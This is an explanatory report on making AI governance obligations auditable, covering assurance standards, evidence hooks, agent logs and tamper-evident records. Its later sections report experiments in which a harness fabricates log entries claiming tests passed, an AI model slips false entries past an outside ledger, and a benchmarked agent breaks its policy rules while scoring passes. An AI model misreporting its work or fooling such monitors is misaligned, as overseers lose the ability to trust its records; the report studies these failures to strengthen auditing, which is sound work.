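# When an AI governance obligation can be audited: evidence, defaults and trade-offs

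## Obligations, evidence and audits

An AI governance obligation requires a named party to do something, or refrain from something, when it develops, sells or uses artificial intelligence. Legislatures impose some obligations by statute, and companies take on others, called commitments, by declaring them. An audit is a structured, independent check of whether the party met the obligation. An audit is possible only if someone can specify in advance which records would show that the party met or broke the obligation, and can then obtain those records. Whether an obligation meets that condition depends a good deal on its wording. The vocabulary for judging the wording comes mostly from accounting and quality management, which have a much longer history of checking statements against records.

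In late 2026, AI obligations come from several kinds of source, of which statutes carry the most legal weight. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging of events. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) dates that duty from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. New York City's Local Law 144 is narrower and requires a bias audit of automated tools for hiring and promotion. Codes of practice, such as the EU's code for general-purpose AI models, sit between law and self-regulation. Management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 set out how an organisation should run its AI work. Developers also publish frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they will assess and manage severe risks from their most capable models.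 *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies with one in May 2025. Voluntary pledges, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, are the loosest kind of obligation.

Auditors can check compliance with any of these. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) lists both statutes and an organisation's own policies as possible audit criteria in its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026). Making an obligation legally binding affects the consequences of a breach but does not by itself make the breach detectable.

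### The parts of an obligation

An AI developer might publish the promise "we will test each new model for dangerous capabilities before release". Dangerous capabilities here are abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or mount a large cyberattack. The promise is less definite than it sounds.

| Part | Words in the promise | What the words leave open |
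|---|---|---|
| Who | "we" | Which company or team; whether an outside contractor's tests count |
| What | "test for dangerous capabilities" | Which capabilities, which tests, how thorough |
| When | "before release" | Whether testing must finish by then or only begin |
| Trigger | "each new model", once the developer means to release it | Whether an updated version is new; whether a trial with a few customers is a release |

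The trigger is the condition that must hold before the obligation applies. In this promise, "release" sets the deadline and is also part of the trigger. A developer that used a powerful model inside the company for a year without releasing it would not have to test it. The promise also doesn't require anyone to act on the results, so the developer could find a dangerous capability, release the model the next day and still have kept the promise.

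### Claims, records and evidence

Suppose the developer releases a model in June and announces that it tested the model as promised. The announcement is a claim, which may be true or false, and is separate from the testing itself. Accountants make the same distinction in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard for work on matters other than past financial accounts. In its terms, the testing is the "underlying subject matter", and the result of measuring it against a yardstick is the "subject matter information".

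A record is anything a person wrote down or a system stored, such as a log of test runs, a signed report, or the entry that opened the model to customers. A record is evidence only in relation to a claim. ISO defines audit evidence as "records, statements of fact or other information" that are verifiable and relevant to the audit's criteria. A test log from May is evidence that tests took place, but the auditor also needs a record of the release date to show that they took place before release. A company's blog post about "rigorous testing" is also a record, but on its own it establishes little more than that the company made the claim. Evidence can also count against a claim, and IAASB treats the absence of information as evidence, for example when someone refuses to provide a statement that the auditor has requested.

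Companies' records often don't show whether they met an obligation. "We have a testing process" may mean that the company has a written policy requiring staff to test. It may mean that somebody has designed a control, such as a release system that blocks publication until the head of safety uploads a test report. Or it may mean that the control operated, so that in June the system held the model back until the report arrived. Only evidence of operation bears directly on whether the developer kept its promise for the June model. Under ISAE 3000, an accountant who gives the higher of the standard's two levels of assurance has to evaluate the design of the relevant controls over the information and establish that the company has put them in place, by doing more than asking the staff responsible. The accountant must also test whether those controls worked in practice if they plan to rely on them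 or cannot get enough evidence in other ways.

Homewood and colleagues sort the material for reviewing a safety framework in a similar way. Organisation charts and public documents show how a company intends to govern itself, and internal reports show how it turns those intentions into procedures. Staff interviews and technical systems give more direct evidence of what people and models do. Zhao writes that the configuration of an AI agent (a system that takes actions, such as sending email) can show what the agent was able to do, but only the record of a run shows what it did.

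### Audit and assurance

ISO defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the auditee fulfils the audit criteria. The criteria are the requirements with which the auditor compares the evidence. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) is stricter about the criteria for auditing algorithms. They must be "verifiable or observable conditions" that allow an unambiguous opinion on the evidence available to the auditor. The paper distinguishes audits from risk assessments for the same reason, since an audit has to end in a determination, such as pass or fail, whereas a risk assessment can end in a ranked list of risks.

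An audit of compliance does not settle whether the obligation was a good one. Homewood and colleagues keep the two questions apart as compliance review, which asks whether a company follows its framework, and adequacy review, which asks whether the framework and its implementation are enough to mitigate the risks. A developer with feeble tests could pass a compliance review and fail an adequacy review. (They write "review" because they associate "audit" with legal duties and more formal procedures. ISO uses "audit" for checks against voluntary and legal requirements alike.)

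Assurance is the broader service. The IAASB defines an assurance engagement as one in which a practitioner gathers evidence to express a conclusion that raises the confidence of people other than the party responsible for the matter. It involves at least three parties: the responsible party, the practitioner and the intended users of the report. The practitioner can give either reasonable or limited assurance. With reasonable assurance, the practitioner states an opinion, for instance that the company has complied with a given law in all material respects. With limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and reports only having found nothing to suggest that the company failed to comply. Readers who skim a report can easily mistake limited assurance for an opinion that the company complied.

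ISAE 3000 remains in use, but its text and scope are changing. IAASB (2026) made narrow amendments in January on the use of outside experts. According to Accounting Today's *IAASB adds guidance on sustainability assurance*, ISAE 3000 will stop applying to sustainability reports in jurisdictions that adopt the board's standards once a dedicated sustainability assurance standard takes effect in December 2026.

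### Suitable criteria and obtainable evidence

Before accepting an engagement under ISAE 3000, a practitioner must establish that certain preconditions hold. The two that matter most for AI obligations are that the criteria are suitable and that the practitioner expects to be able to obtain the evidence needed for a conclusion.

Suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The example promise has a problem with reliability. The IAASB considers a criterion reliable if different practitioners can use it to reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. Two competent reviewers given only the words "dangerous capabilities" may well choose different capabilities and different tests, so that one finds the promise kept and the other finds it broken. The board rules out "vague descriptions of expectations" as criteria. The criteria's neutrality would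 be in doubt if the developer defined the required tests as whichever ones it had already run. They would be incomplete if they left out something that could change a reader's decision, such as whether the tested version was the released one.

The board presumes that criteria in a law are suitable unless something indicates otherwise. It does not presume this of a framework that a company has written for itself. Users of the assurance report must also have access to the criteria, which can limit the report's audience. For example, ICAEW, a British accountancy body, notes that when the criteria are in the terms of a contract, their confidentiality affects who can have the report.

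As for obtainable evidence, IAASB names several ordinary reasons why it may be missing. Applied to the June release, they might look like this:

- the developer appoints the auditor in September, too late to observe any test
- its retention policy has already deleted the test logs
- its systems never stored which version of the model the team tested
- it has the logs and will not hand them over

None of these shows that the developer skipped the tests, yet each could leave an auditor unable to conclude that the tests took place.

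If a precondition is missing and the parties cannot fix this, the practitioner must decline the work as an assurance engagement unless law or regulation requires it. The practitioner cannot offer limited assurance instead, because a subject that is unfit for reasonable assurance is also unfit for limited assurance. A shortage of evidence is not an acceptable reason to switch from reasonable to limited assurance during an engagement either. However, the practitioner may take on a part of the subject for which suitable criteria exist. For example, an auditor could agree to determine whether a test report existed on the release date but decline to determine whether the testing covered "dangerous capabilities".

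Sometimes the practitioner discovers the shortage of evidence only after starting work. If the missing evidence could matter widely enough, the practitioner disclaims a conclusion, which means stating that there was not enough evidence to form one. A practitioner gives an adverse conclusion, by contrast, after finding that the company's statement is wrong.

### How much evidence, and how good

Evidence has to be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, meaning relevant and reliable. Auditors need more evidence when the risk of error is higher and less when the evidence is better, but the IAASB warns that more evidence may not make up for poor quality. For example, fifty emails in which managers assure each other that testing went well may be weaker evidence than one time-stamped log.

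The board offers some rules of thumb for judging how reliable evidence is. Evidence from outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it, and inside evidence is more reliable when the controls over it work. An auditor's direct observations are better than secondhand accounts, and a document written at the time is better than a later recollection. All of these rules have exceptions. An outside source, for example, may be ignorant or biased. Agreement between different sources gives more assurance than each source does alone, and if sources conflict, the auditor must find out why.

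Because the obligation in the example applies to "each new model", it covers a period rather than a single moment, and assurance over a period is generally harder to obtain. An excellent report on one model doesn't show that the developer met the obligation for the others. An auditor can check every model if a developer releases four a year, but usually has to work from samples if an obligation covers millions of actions by an AI agent. A clean result this year also doesn't show that the process will still work next year.

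### Internal, customer and third-party audits

ISO distinguishes audits by who conducts them. In an internal, or first-party, audit, the organisation checks itself or somebody checks it on the organisation's behalf. In a second-party audit, a party with an interest in the organisation checks it. This is typically a customer, such as a bank that inspects a developer's test reports before buying access to a model. In a third-party audit, the auditor is an independent auditing organisation, which may be one that issues certificates, or a government agency or regulator.

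Lam and colleagues count audits by outside contractors as internal when they lack robust safeguards against conflicts of interest. Outsiders tend to give internal audits little credit, which *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) attributes partly to companies rarely sharing the results. Journalists and campaigners often probe a system without access to its internals. Their work can expose real faults, but Lam and colleagues do not regard it as an audit in the usual sense because it lacks the formal access they require.

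An auditor with access can test the model directly or verify the evidence from the developer's own tests. Lam and colleagues favour verification because it is more efficient and because auditors who run the tests may lack the distance to judge them impartially. They concede that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. Verification suits the example promise because the question is whether the developer tested, but it makes the audit depend on the records the developer kept.

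### The evidence hook

Verma and colleagues define auditability as an AI system's capacity to be evaluated systematically and independently against standards set in advance. They distinguish it from transparency, which is the availability of information about a system, and from explainability, which makes the system's workings understandable to people. By their definition, a model whose inner workings nobody understands can still be auditable if its documents, data trails and logs are good enough.

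Their definition applies to systems, and an obligation can fail it even when the system meets it. A developer may log everything and still have made a promise that no log entry could contradict. Such a promise lacks an evidence hook, a working term (not one from the auditing standards) for the part of an obligation that names the record by which others can check performance, who writes that record and who may see it. The writer matters because trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it, as Zhao argues in requiring a claim about an AI agent to name its policy, scope, records and their writers.

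The commitment "We will test each new model for dangerous capabilities before release" has no evidence hook. It doesn't mention a report or log, so the developer can decide afterward what to offer as proof. It also doesn't specify whether the testing team, the release team or an outside evaluator writes the record, and it gives nobody outside the company a right to see any evidence. A second sentence could fix this: "The testing team will file a dated report for each model, the access system will log the moment the first outside user gains entry, and an external reviewer may read both." The reviewer could then compare the date of the report with the date in the access log, which come from separate sources. But the reviewer would still have no agreed way to decide which capabilities count as dangerous or whether an update counts as a new model.

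## What makes an obligation auditable

An auditable obligation needs both an evidence hook and a rule for reaching a verdict from the records. Zhao offers a definition that covers both the records and the verdict. It concerns claims about AI agents, but an assertion that the responsible party met an obligation is a similar claim.

### The four elements

By this definition, a claim is auditable when someone has specified four things:

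- the policy, and which version of it applies
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the required records, which the auditor must be able to obtain from named writers
- the decision rule for reaching a verdict

All four have to be in place before anyone reaches a verdict, so that a firm can't fit the decision rule to its records.

Zhao adapts the elements from the preconditions in ISAE 3000. The policy serves as the criteria, the actions and period are the subject matter, and the records are the evidence. Zhao uses only that structure and leaves out materiality (how large an error must be before it matters), sampling and the auditor's independence, all of which a professional engagement would have to address.

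A claim like "our agent is safe" doesn't meet the definition, whatever the logs contain. A general duty to keep logs, such as the one in Article 12 of the EU AI Act, doesn't make the claim auditable, because the duty doesn't specify which records, from which writers, would settle a particular claim. Even if a claim was auditable when the firm made it, the auditor may have to report that it is undecidable if someone has since lost a required record.

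### Two earlier definitions

*AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) defines AI auditability as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant artefacts, which can be anything from design documents to logs of the live system, to answer concrete questions about an AI system. The paper draws on two industrial projects. In one, a federal agency used machine learning to extract key details from environmental permits, and its staff wanted to know whether a given run had succeeded. In the other, small companies pooled health data on a shared platform, and an auditor might ask whether the platform had checked users' consent when it collected the data.

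This definition rightly starts with the question to be answered rather than the evidence, and the paper warns that developers neither can nor should record everything. But the definition doesn't require anyone to state in advance which answer would count as a failure, or who wrote the artefact that supplies the answer. A completion flag that the system set itself could therefore be enough to answer yes to "Did this run succeed?"

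In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked what an auditor would need to defend a verdict on an agent's action, and arrived at five dimensions of auditability. Each can fail while the other four hold.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows a database query without its arguments or result |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits a blocked first attempt and the retry that followed |
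| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | The log has no field for the approval that the policy requires |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names the agent that made a call but not the agent that delegated the task |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Someone can edit the log without leaving a trace |

In Nian and colleagues' framework, checking a policy has three possible outcomes: comply, violate and undecidable. They prove that the outcome is undecidable if the policy depends on a field missing from all the relevant log entries, however many events the log holds. For example, if no entry has an approval field, the log can't show whether anyone approved an action. They concede that the result isn't deep, but it means that whoever designs the log format decides, perhaps without noticing, which policies anyone can later check.

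The framework has only been worked out for "structural" policies, meaning rules a machine can check, such as "this tool requires prior user approval". Its developers haven't carried out a complete audit of a deployed system, and all their supporting evidence comes from tools they built.

Zhao, who also worked on *Auditable Agents*, extends that paper's treatment of policies from single actions to claims about many actions. These claims are harder to audit because a perfect record of one email can show that the email complied, but not that the agent sent no others.

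### A claim about email approvals

Zhao considers a firm whose AI agent summarises the documents in a client's folder and emails them to people outside the firm. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Three systems produce relevant records. The agent keeps its own log. An authorization server issues permissions, called grants, and logs who approved them, and the firm's identity team exports these records. A mail gateway, through which every external email must pass, logs each delivery and computes a hash of each attachment, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes.

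| Element | As the firm states it | As a checkable claim |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and version | None named | Policy P-7, version 3: before sending, a signed-in person must approve a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash |
| Actions and period | "Every external email", no dates | Every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | None named | Agent log (the agent), grant log (the authorization server), delivery log (the mail gateway) |
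| Decision rule | None | A rule with three verdicts: supported, contradicted, undecidable |

The checkable claim is narrower than the original. It excludes emails without attachments, and it allows a person to approve a batch of documents for one recipient at once. A customer who read the firm's statement might have thought someone checked each message.

Under the decision rule, the claim is contradicted if the records establish that the agent took an action within the claim's scope that broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records capture every action in scope, and all of those actions conform to the policy. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor must name the missing record. When the violation is that something was missing, as when an email is sent without a grant, the log that should contain the grant must also be complete for the relevant period, because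 the grant may have existed but be missing from an incomplete log.

The case then runs through five states of the evidence, labelled A to E.

In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step and allows the agent to email any domain, although the task involves a single outside lawyer. That broad permission may be a good reason to tighten the settings. But a configuration doesn't record emails, so the auditor can't tell whether the claim about March is true.

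In State B, an email labelled tx-19 was sent on 4 March. The agent's log lists a grant. The authorization server logged a user's approval of that grant at 10:02:11, for the same recipient and the same attachment hash. Four seconds later, the gateway logged the delivery with a matching hash that it had computed itself. The three separately written records match, so this email met P-7. Verifying the claim about March still requires a match for every other delivery.

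In State C, the agent's log for tx-23, sent on 6 March, shows that someone confirmed the email in the agent's chat window, but it includes no reference to a grant. The gateway logged the delivery. The server's log is complete for the period in which anyone could have issued a grant, and it contains none that covers this email. The user may well have wanted to send it, but P-7 requires a grant, and a click in the agent's own interface isn't one. The email therefore violated P-7, which contradicts the claim about March.

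State D looks similar at first. The agent's log for tx-31 names no grant and lacks the correlation identifier, a shared label that lets an auditor match entries across logs. The firm also lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. As with tx-23, no surviving record contains a grant, but this time the log that should hold one has a hole in it. The email is undecidable, and reporting a violation would be a mistake. The auditor reports the lost log separately, as a failure of record-keeping. (Whether the firm should bear the cost of that silence is a further question.)

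In State E, the agent's log carries a valid signature and passes every integrity check, but it lists three external emails with attachments while the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server holds no grant for the fourth email, so the agent broke P-7 if it sent the email. If a person sent it, the email falls outside the claim. The verdict is undecidable until another record, such as an identifier for the program that connected to the gateway, shows who sent the email.

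The two emails are undecidable, but tx-23 is enough to contradict the claim. Without tx-23, the claim would have been undecidable until the auditor had matched every delivery in March to a grant.

Zhao invented these records for teaching, ran no agent, and did not test the method. The chapter describes a suitable test, which would involve planting known violations among complete records, deleting fields or whole logs, and counting the correct verdicts, including correct uses of "undecidable". Until someone runs this test, there is no evidence on how often auditors using the method would reach the right verdict or how long they would need.

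### Measuring coverage

Nian and colleagues define a log's action coverage rate as the number of policy-relevant actions it records divided by the number that took place. If the agent sent all four emails in State E, its log, which records three, has a coverage rate of 3/4, or 75%. If a person sent the fourth, the rate is 3/3, or 100%. An auditor can't calculate the rate from the agent's log alone, because the denominator comes from the gateway.

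A second measure, record fidelity, is the average share of the necessary details that the log keeps for the actions it covers. Suppose the auditor needs the recipient, the attachment hash and the time of each email. If two of the three entries contain all of these and the third has only the time, fidelity is (1 + 1 + 1/3) / 3, or about 78%. A log can have full coverage and still be nearly useless if each entry records only that the agent used its email tool.

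The paper leaves each organisation to decide how much coverage is enough and gives no guidance on choosing a threshold. A claim about *every* email requires full coverage. At 99% coverage of 10,000 emails, 100 would be missing, and any of them could be a violation. The agent's own log can be incomplete, as long as it and the gateway's log together capture every email.

This is Zhao's first condition for supporting a claim about an agent, and financial auditing has a close equivalent. ISA 315, an international auditing standard, separates occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (the record includes every event). To test occurrence, an auditor starts from an entry in the agent's log and looks for the matching delivery at the gateway. Testing completeness goes the other way, from a delivery to the matching log entry, and only this test reveals the fourth email.

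The direction also matters for the promise to test each new model. A reviewer who starts from the filed test reports won't find a model that nobody tested, so they have to start from the access system's list of released models and ask for a report on each.

### Why identical records force an undecidable verdict

Zhao proves that an agent's own log can never be enough to support a claim of this kind. The proof uses a simplified model with two kinds of record-writer. The audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) may leave actions out of its records but never records one it didn't take. Independent writers, such as a gateway run by another team, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party can't alter or forge their records. The model also assumes that when an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave it. A decision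 rule is "sound" if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

Suppose that in one possible history of March, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants. In another, it also sends *c* without a grant and leaves *c* out of its log. The log lists only *a* and *b* in both histories, so a rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable".

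Whatever the number of emails or the quality of the agent's log, a clean-looking log is also consistent with a history containing one more violation that the agent left out. Adding the gateway's log separates the two histories, because the email *c* appears in it only if the agent sent *c*. To show that sending *c* was a violation, the auditor also needs a complete grant log with no grant for *c*, since somebody may have approved the email.

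It is therefore much easier to contradict a claim than to support it. To contradict the claim about March, an auditor needs one authenticated email and a grant log that is complete for the period in which someone could have approved that email, even if the records for the rest of the month are incomplete or unreliable. To support the claim, the auditor needs records that would have exposed a violation at any point in the month, and a firm without them may be unable to prove that its agent complied, even if it did.

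Independent records are necessary but not sufficient. If the agent can send email without going through the gateway, the gateway's log doesn't show that every email was recorded. Forcing actions through a single checkpoint appears to be practical. Nian and colleagues report that a tool from their own group, which intercepts an agent's tool calls before they run, added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. That figure doesn't show that an agent couldn't bypass the tool.

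Two of the model's assumptions are questionable. The first concerns the agent's log, because the software that runs an agent can invent log entries as well as omit them. Allowing for invented entries only adds to the histories that fit the same records, so the proof about support still holds. But it weakens contradictions, since the verdict on tx-23 relies partly on the agent's own log to show that the agent sent the email, rather than a person using its account. The second is the independence of the records. In the email case, the agent, the server and the gateway all belong to the same firm. The gateway's log may be independent of the team that runs the agent, but an auditor who distrusts the whole firm has no outside record to check.

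### Approval of a specific action

The second condition concerns which arguments a person approved, meaning the values that determine an action's effect. For an email, these include the recipient and the attachment. The log entry "user approved sending an email" would be the same whether the email carried the file the user intended or the wrong one. P-7 avoids this ambiguity by requiring each grant to specify the recipient and the attachment's hash.

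The two-histories argument applies here too. If the independent records don't show that a person approved these particular values, the same records also fit a history in which nobody approved them, so no sound rule can return "supported". Companies have long guarded against the equivalent problem with payments by having one person approve a payment and another make it, with a separate record of the approval, whereas AI agents often record their own approvals.

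Technical standards for agents only partly address this. A September 2026 draft from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, states that confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization". However, Zhao finds that the draft's minimum fields for audit logs include the requested action but not its arguments, such as the recipient. A log that met the minimum could show that the agent asked to send an email but not to whom.

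Zhao argues that approval for a well-defined batch of actions remains checkable, and that requiring a person to approve each action individually could encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine proposes. Neither kind of approval shows that the person understood what they approved.

### Tamper-evident logs

The third condition is to check a log's completeness separately from its integrity. Integrity means that nobody has changed the entries since the system wrote them. A common way to protect it is a hash chain. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a simple one. Each entry stores the previous entry's hash and its own, which the software computes from the entry's contents and the previous hash. The first entry uses a fixed starting value in place of a previous hash. To verify the log, a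 program recomputes the hashes from the beginning and reports the first mismatch.

If someone changes the 40th of 100 entries, its stored hash no longer matches its contents. If they recompute that hash, it no longer matches the copy in entry 41, and so on to the end of the log. But someone who controls the whole log can recompute every hash from entry 40 onward, and the altered log will pass verification. An outside party can detect this only if it has already kept a copy of one of the later hashes, known as a checkpoint.

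None of this helps with an event that was never logged. If an agent sends four emails and only three are logged, the hash chain over those three still verifies. Signatures and outside checkpoints don't help either, because they cover only the entries that the audited party submitted, which are the same whether the agent sent three emails or four. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a tamper-evident recorder for AI agents, lists completeness as a non-goal. Nian and colleagues grade log integrity on a four-step scale (no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed), and a log with missing entries can reach the top grade. They also point out that signing a log later can't show that nobody altered it before then.

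The same limit applies to records of human and institutional decisions. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) made 164 variants of three invented decision records, giving each variant one defect. An automatic format check rejected every variant that lacked a required field and accepted all the rest. A record that was well formed but false passed every check he devised, including three stricter ones.

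An auditor can detect omissions from a log if someone commits beforehand to the full set of events it should contain. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) applies this method to agent evaluations. In a trial on 30 transactions, the method distinguished complete evidence from a record missing its final entry. It suits evaluations because the tester knows the list of tasks at the start. Nobody can list in advance the emails a deployed agent will send in a given month, so a claim about them needs a second record made as they are sent.

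### An experiment with self-kept and outside logs

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of log on working software. The harness, the program that connects an AI model to its tools, normally writes the log of what the agent did. The researchers added a hash chain to the log of a programming harness called aider, then modified the harness to write false entries as it ran. In 14 runs, it left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model had never produced, claiming that the agent had re-run all the tests and that every one had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 runs because the harness computed the hashes from entries that were already false.

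A process outside the harness kept its own ledger of every message to and from the model, every program that started and every file that changed. The researchers compared this ledger with the harness's log in both directions, much as an auditor tests occurrence and completeness. Anything found only in the ledger was an omission, and anything found only in the log was a fabrication. The comparison exposed all 14 omissions and all 14 fabrications.

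This was the easiest of the tests, because the researchers knew in advance what was false. For a harder one, they altered 115 logs in five formats, from runs they had not used to write their comparison rules, and the comparison caught 109 of the alterations. The rate of false alarms in that test is hard to interpret, because the researchers wrote part of their list of exemptions for harmless mismatches after reading the logs. The check for fabrications flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs with only the exemptions they had named beforehand, and one with the full list.

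They therefore fixed every rule before collecting 84 more runs with a model from a third company. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for fabrications flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs. The check for omissions correctly flagged 15 of them. In those runs, SWE-agent, a widely used harness, had failed to log some of the model's tool calls and left no sign of the gap. This happened mostly because SWE-agent rejects a reply that contains several calls at once and records neither the reply nor the rejection.

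Careful reading was a poor substitute for the outside ledger. Three people judged each of the 115 altered logs and each of the unaltered originals. By majority vote, they flagged 37% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 10% of the originals. The best of three AI readers flagged 49% and 5%. Dai and colleagues also examined sixteen agent frameworks with public source code and found none that kept a log an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

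The experiments covered five harnesses and programming tasks limited to seven minutes each, so they provide little evidence about agents that run for days or handle correspondence. They also tested whether logs were faithful, but not whether auditors could reach correct verdicts on a policy. An AI model was also able to fool the ledger. When the researchers gave it the comparison rules and asked it to slip false entries past them, all 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from the log succeeded. A one-line fix then stopped all 50 attempts in a second round, but caused a few false alarms on one log format.

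Whoever runs the outside ledger could also rewrite it. For the 84 runs, the researchers checked their ledger against the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls, and every one matched. An operator that runs its own model has no such provider, so its auditor would have to trust the operator's ledger or find another outside record to check it against.

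## Treating an obligation as non-auditable until its evidence is named

When an obligation names no records, a cautious default is to treat it as non-auditable until somebody names its evidence hook. "Non-auditable by default" is a working term, but the idea is close to the condition Zhao sets for claims about AI agents.

Labelling an obligation non-auditable by default means only that outsiders have no agreed way to check whether it has been met. It does not imply that anyone has failed to meet it. A developer that promises to test new models, but does not specify what record will show the tests were done, may still test every model carefully.

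A legislator, a customer negotiating a contract or the developer itself can remove the "non-auditable" label by naming the evidence. That alone doesn't make the obligation auditable, because someone must also set the criterion, the scope and the decision rule in advance. Naming a record in September also does little to help audit tests that were due in May, unless someone happened to keep that record.

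### What the label does not mean

It is easy to confuse "non-auditable" with several other complaints about an obligation.

| Complaint | AI example | Why it differs from "non-auditable" |
|---|---|---|
| Non-binding | An Internet Engineering Task Force draft has the rule that audit records "MUST be tamper-evident", but a draft creates no legal duty | An auditor can still test whether a log meets the rule |
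| Unenforceable | No authority can enforce the EU AI Act's logging duty for the Act's listed high-risk uses before 2 December 2027 | An engineer can already inspect whether a system records events automatically |
| Vague | "Our agent is safe" | The criterion is missing, and naming a log doesn't supply one |
| Breached | The email tx-23 went out without the grant that policy P-7 required | The records were good enough to establish the breach |
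| Auditable but never audited | A firm keeps all three logs needed for the March email claim, and nobody asks for them | Someone could start the audit tomorrow |

Vague obligations often also fail to name a record that an auditor could check, but the two defects can occur separately. "No employee will discuss an unreleased model with investors" is fairly precise but names no record. "The safety team will file a report on whether the model is acceptable" names a record but doesn't define "acceptable".

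The default is about how people write obligations, so it doesn't cover lost records. When the firm in the email case lost an hour of its server's log, the fault was in its record-keeping.

### Aspirational and governance-only commitments

An aspirational commitment states a goal but no criterion by which anyone could find it broken. A governance-only commitment directs decisions inside an organisation but gives outsiders no means of checking performance. A developer could rewrite an aspirational commitment in two steps:

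- **Aspirational:** "We will release new models responsibly."
- **Governance-only:** "Our safety committee will review each new model before release."
- **Auditable:** "Before anyone outside the company can use a model version, the safety committee will vote on its release, and its secretary will file dated minutes that name the version and the test report, and keep them for five years. The access system will log when outsiders first gained access to each version. Each January an external reviewer will read both records for the previous year. The reviewer will find the commitment broken if any version in the access log lacks earlier minutes, kept if the access log is complete and every version has them, and undecidable otherwise."

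Nothing the company did would clearly contradict the aspirational version. The committee could break the governance-only version by skipping a model. Employees might know this had happened, but an outsider who suspected it would have no document to request. The auditable version gives the reviewer a list of releases to start from. It also makes filing the minutes part of the duty, so missing minutes are themselves a breach.

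The auditable version is also much narrower than the aspirational one. The committee could read an alarming test report, vote to release the model anyway, and still keep its promise. Governance-only commitments can still be useful, since they may change how a company makes decisions, and its internal auditors may be able to check them.

### Observable and verifiable

Contract theory, the branch of economics that studies agreements, distinguishes observable events from verifiable ones, and this distinction explains the trouble with governance-only commitments. An event is observable if the parties to a contract can see it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to whoever enforces the contract, usually a court. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, describe some states of the world as non-contractible because they are unobservable or, "if observable,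 unverifiable by contract enforcers". A contract that leaves such states out is incomplete. *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025) credits Hart and Moore with formalising the theory of incomplete contracts.

Suppose a bank buys access to a model on condition that the developer tests it thoroughly. The bank's engineers visit and see the testers rushing, and the testers know it too. If the dispute goes to court, however, the judge may have only conflicting testimony and a finished test report that would have looked the same after careful testing. A clause that depends on the court's finding cannot treat careful and careless testing differently when both leave the court with the same evidence.

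The bank can still act on what it saw, for instance by not renewing the contract. A regulator or a member of the public has usually seen less.

An evidence hook can sometimes make an observable event verifiable. For example, the contract could require that the testing platform log every case it runs and that the bank get a copy each day. But no log would show whether the testers thought hard about the results. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider contracts between people "usually, and maybe necessarily, incomplete", so expecting a hook for everything that matters would be unrealistic.

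### The argument for the default

A claim of compliance merits only as much confidence as its evidence allows. The party under the obligation usually controls the relevant records, and if nobody makes a record at the time, it can rarely be made later. Outsiders therefore shouldn't count on being able to check an obligation unless someone named those records before the conduct took place.

#### Confidence and evidence

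The premise about confidence is worth stating because people often treat evidence about one thing as if it settled another. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, analysed 456 recorded runs of a customer-service agent in a telecoms benchmark. The benchmark scored each run by its outcome, and 225 passed. Huang then checked the runs against rules drawn from the agent's policy documents. Of the 225 runs that passed, 160 had broken at least one rule, not counting a formatting rule that nearly every run broke.

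One rule forbade the agent from restoring a phone line after a record had shown that the line's contract had ended. This came up in 32 runs. The agent restored the line in 30 of them, and the benchmark scored 22 of those 30 as successes. A pass was therefore very weak evidence that the agent had followed its rules. Huang's methods flagged nothing in 49 runs, but he does not count those runs as evidence of compliance because each method looks only for certain failures.

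Whistleblowers complicate this premise because they can supply evidence that nobody named in advance. If an engineer reports that her team skipped the tests on the June model, confidence in the developer's claim should fall, regardless of which records the developer promised to keep. People may therefore still learn the truth about a "non-auditable" obligation. But auditors can't count on a whistleblower coming forward, and one engineer is better placed to expose a single skipped test than to confirm that other teams tested every model they released.

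#### Control of the records

A company may still control the evidence even though a court can order it to hand over its records. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a catch-22 in disputes over AI and other automated systems. The person asking for evidence can't justify the request without seeing some of the evidence, and the company doesn't have to provide any until the request is justified. The paper calls private control of evidence on these terms the "privatization of proof".

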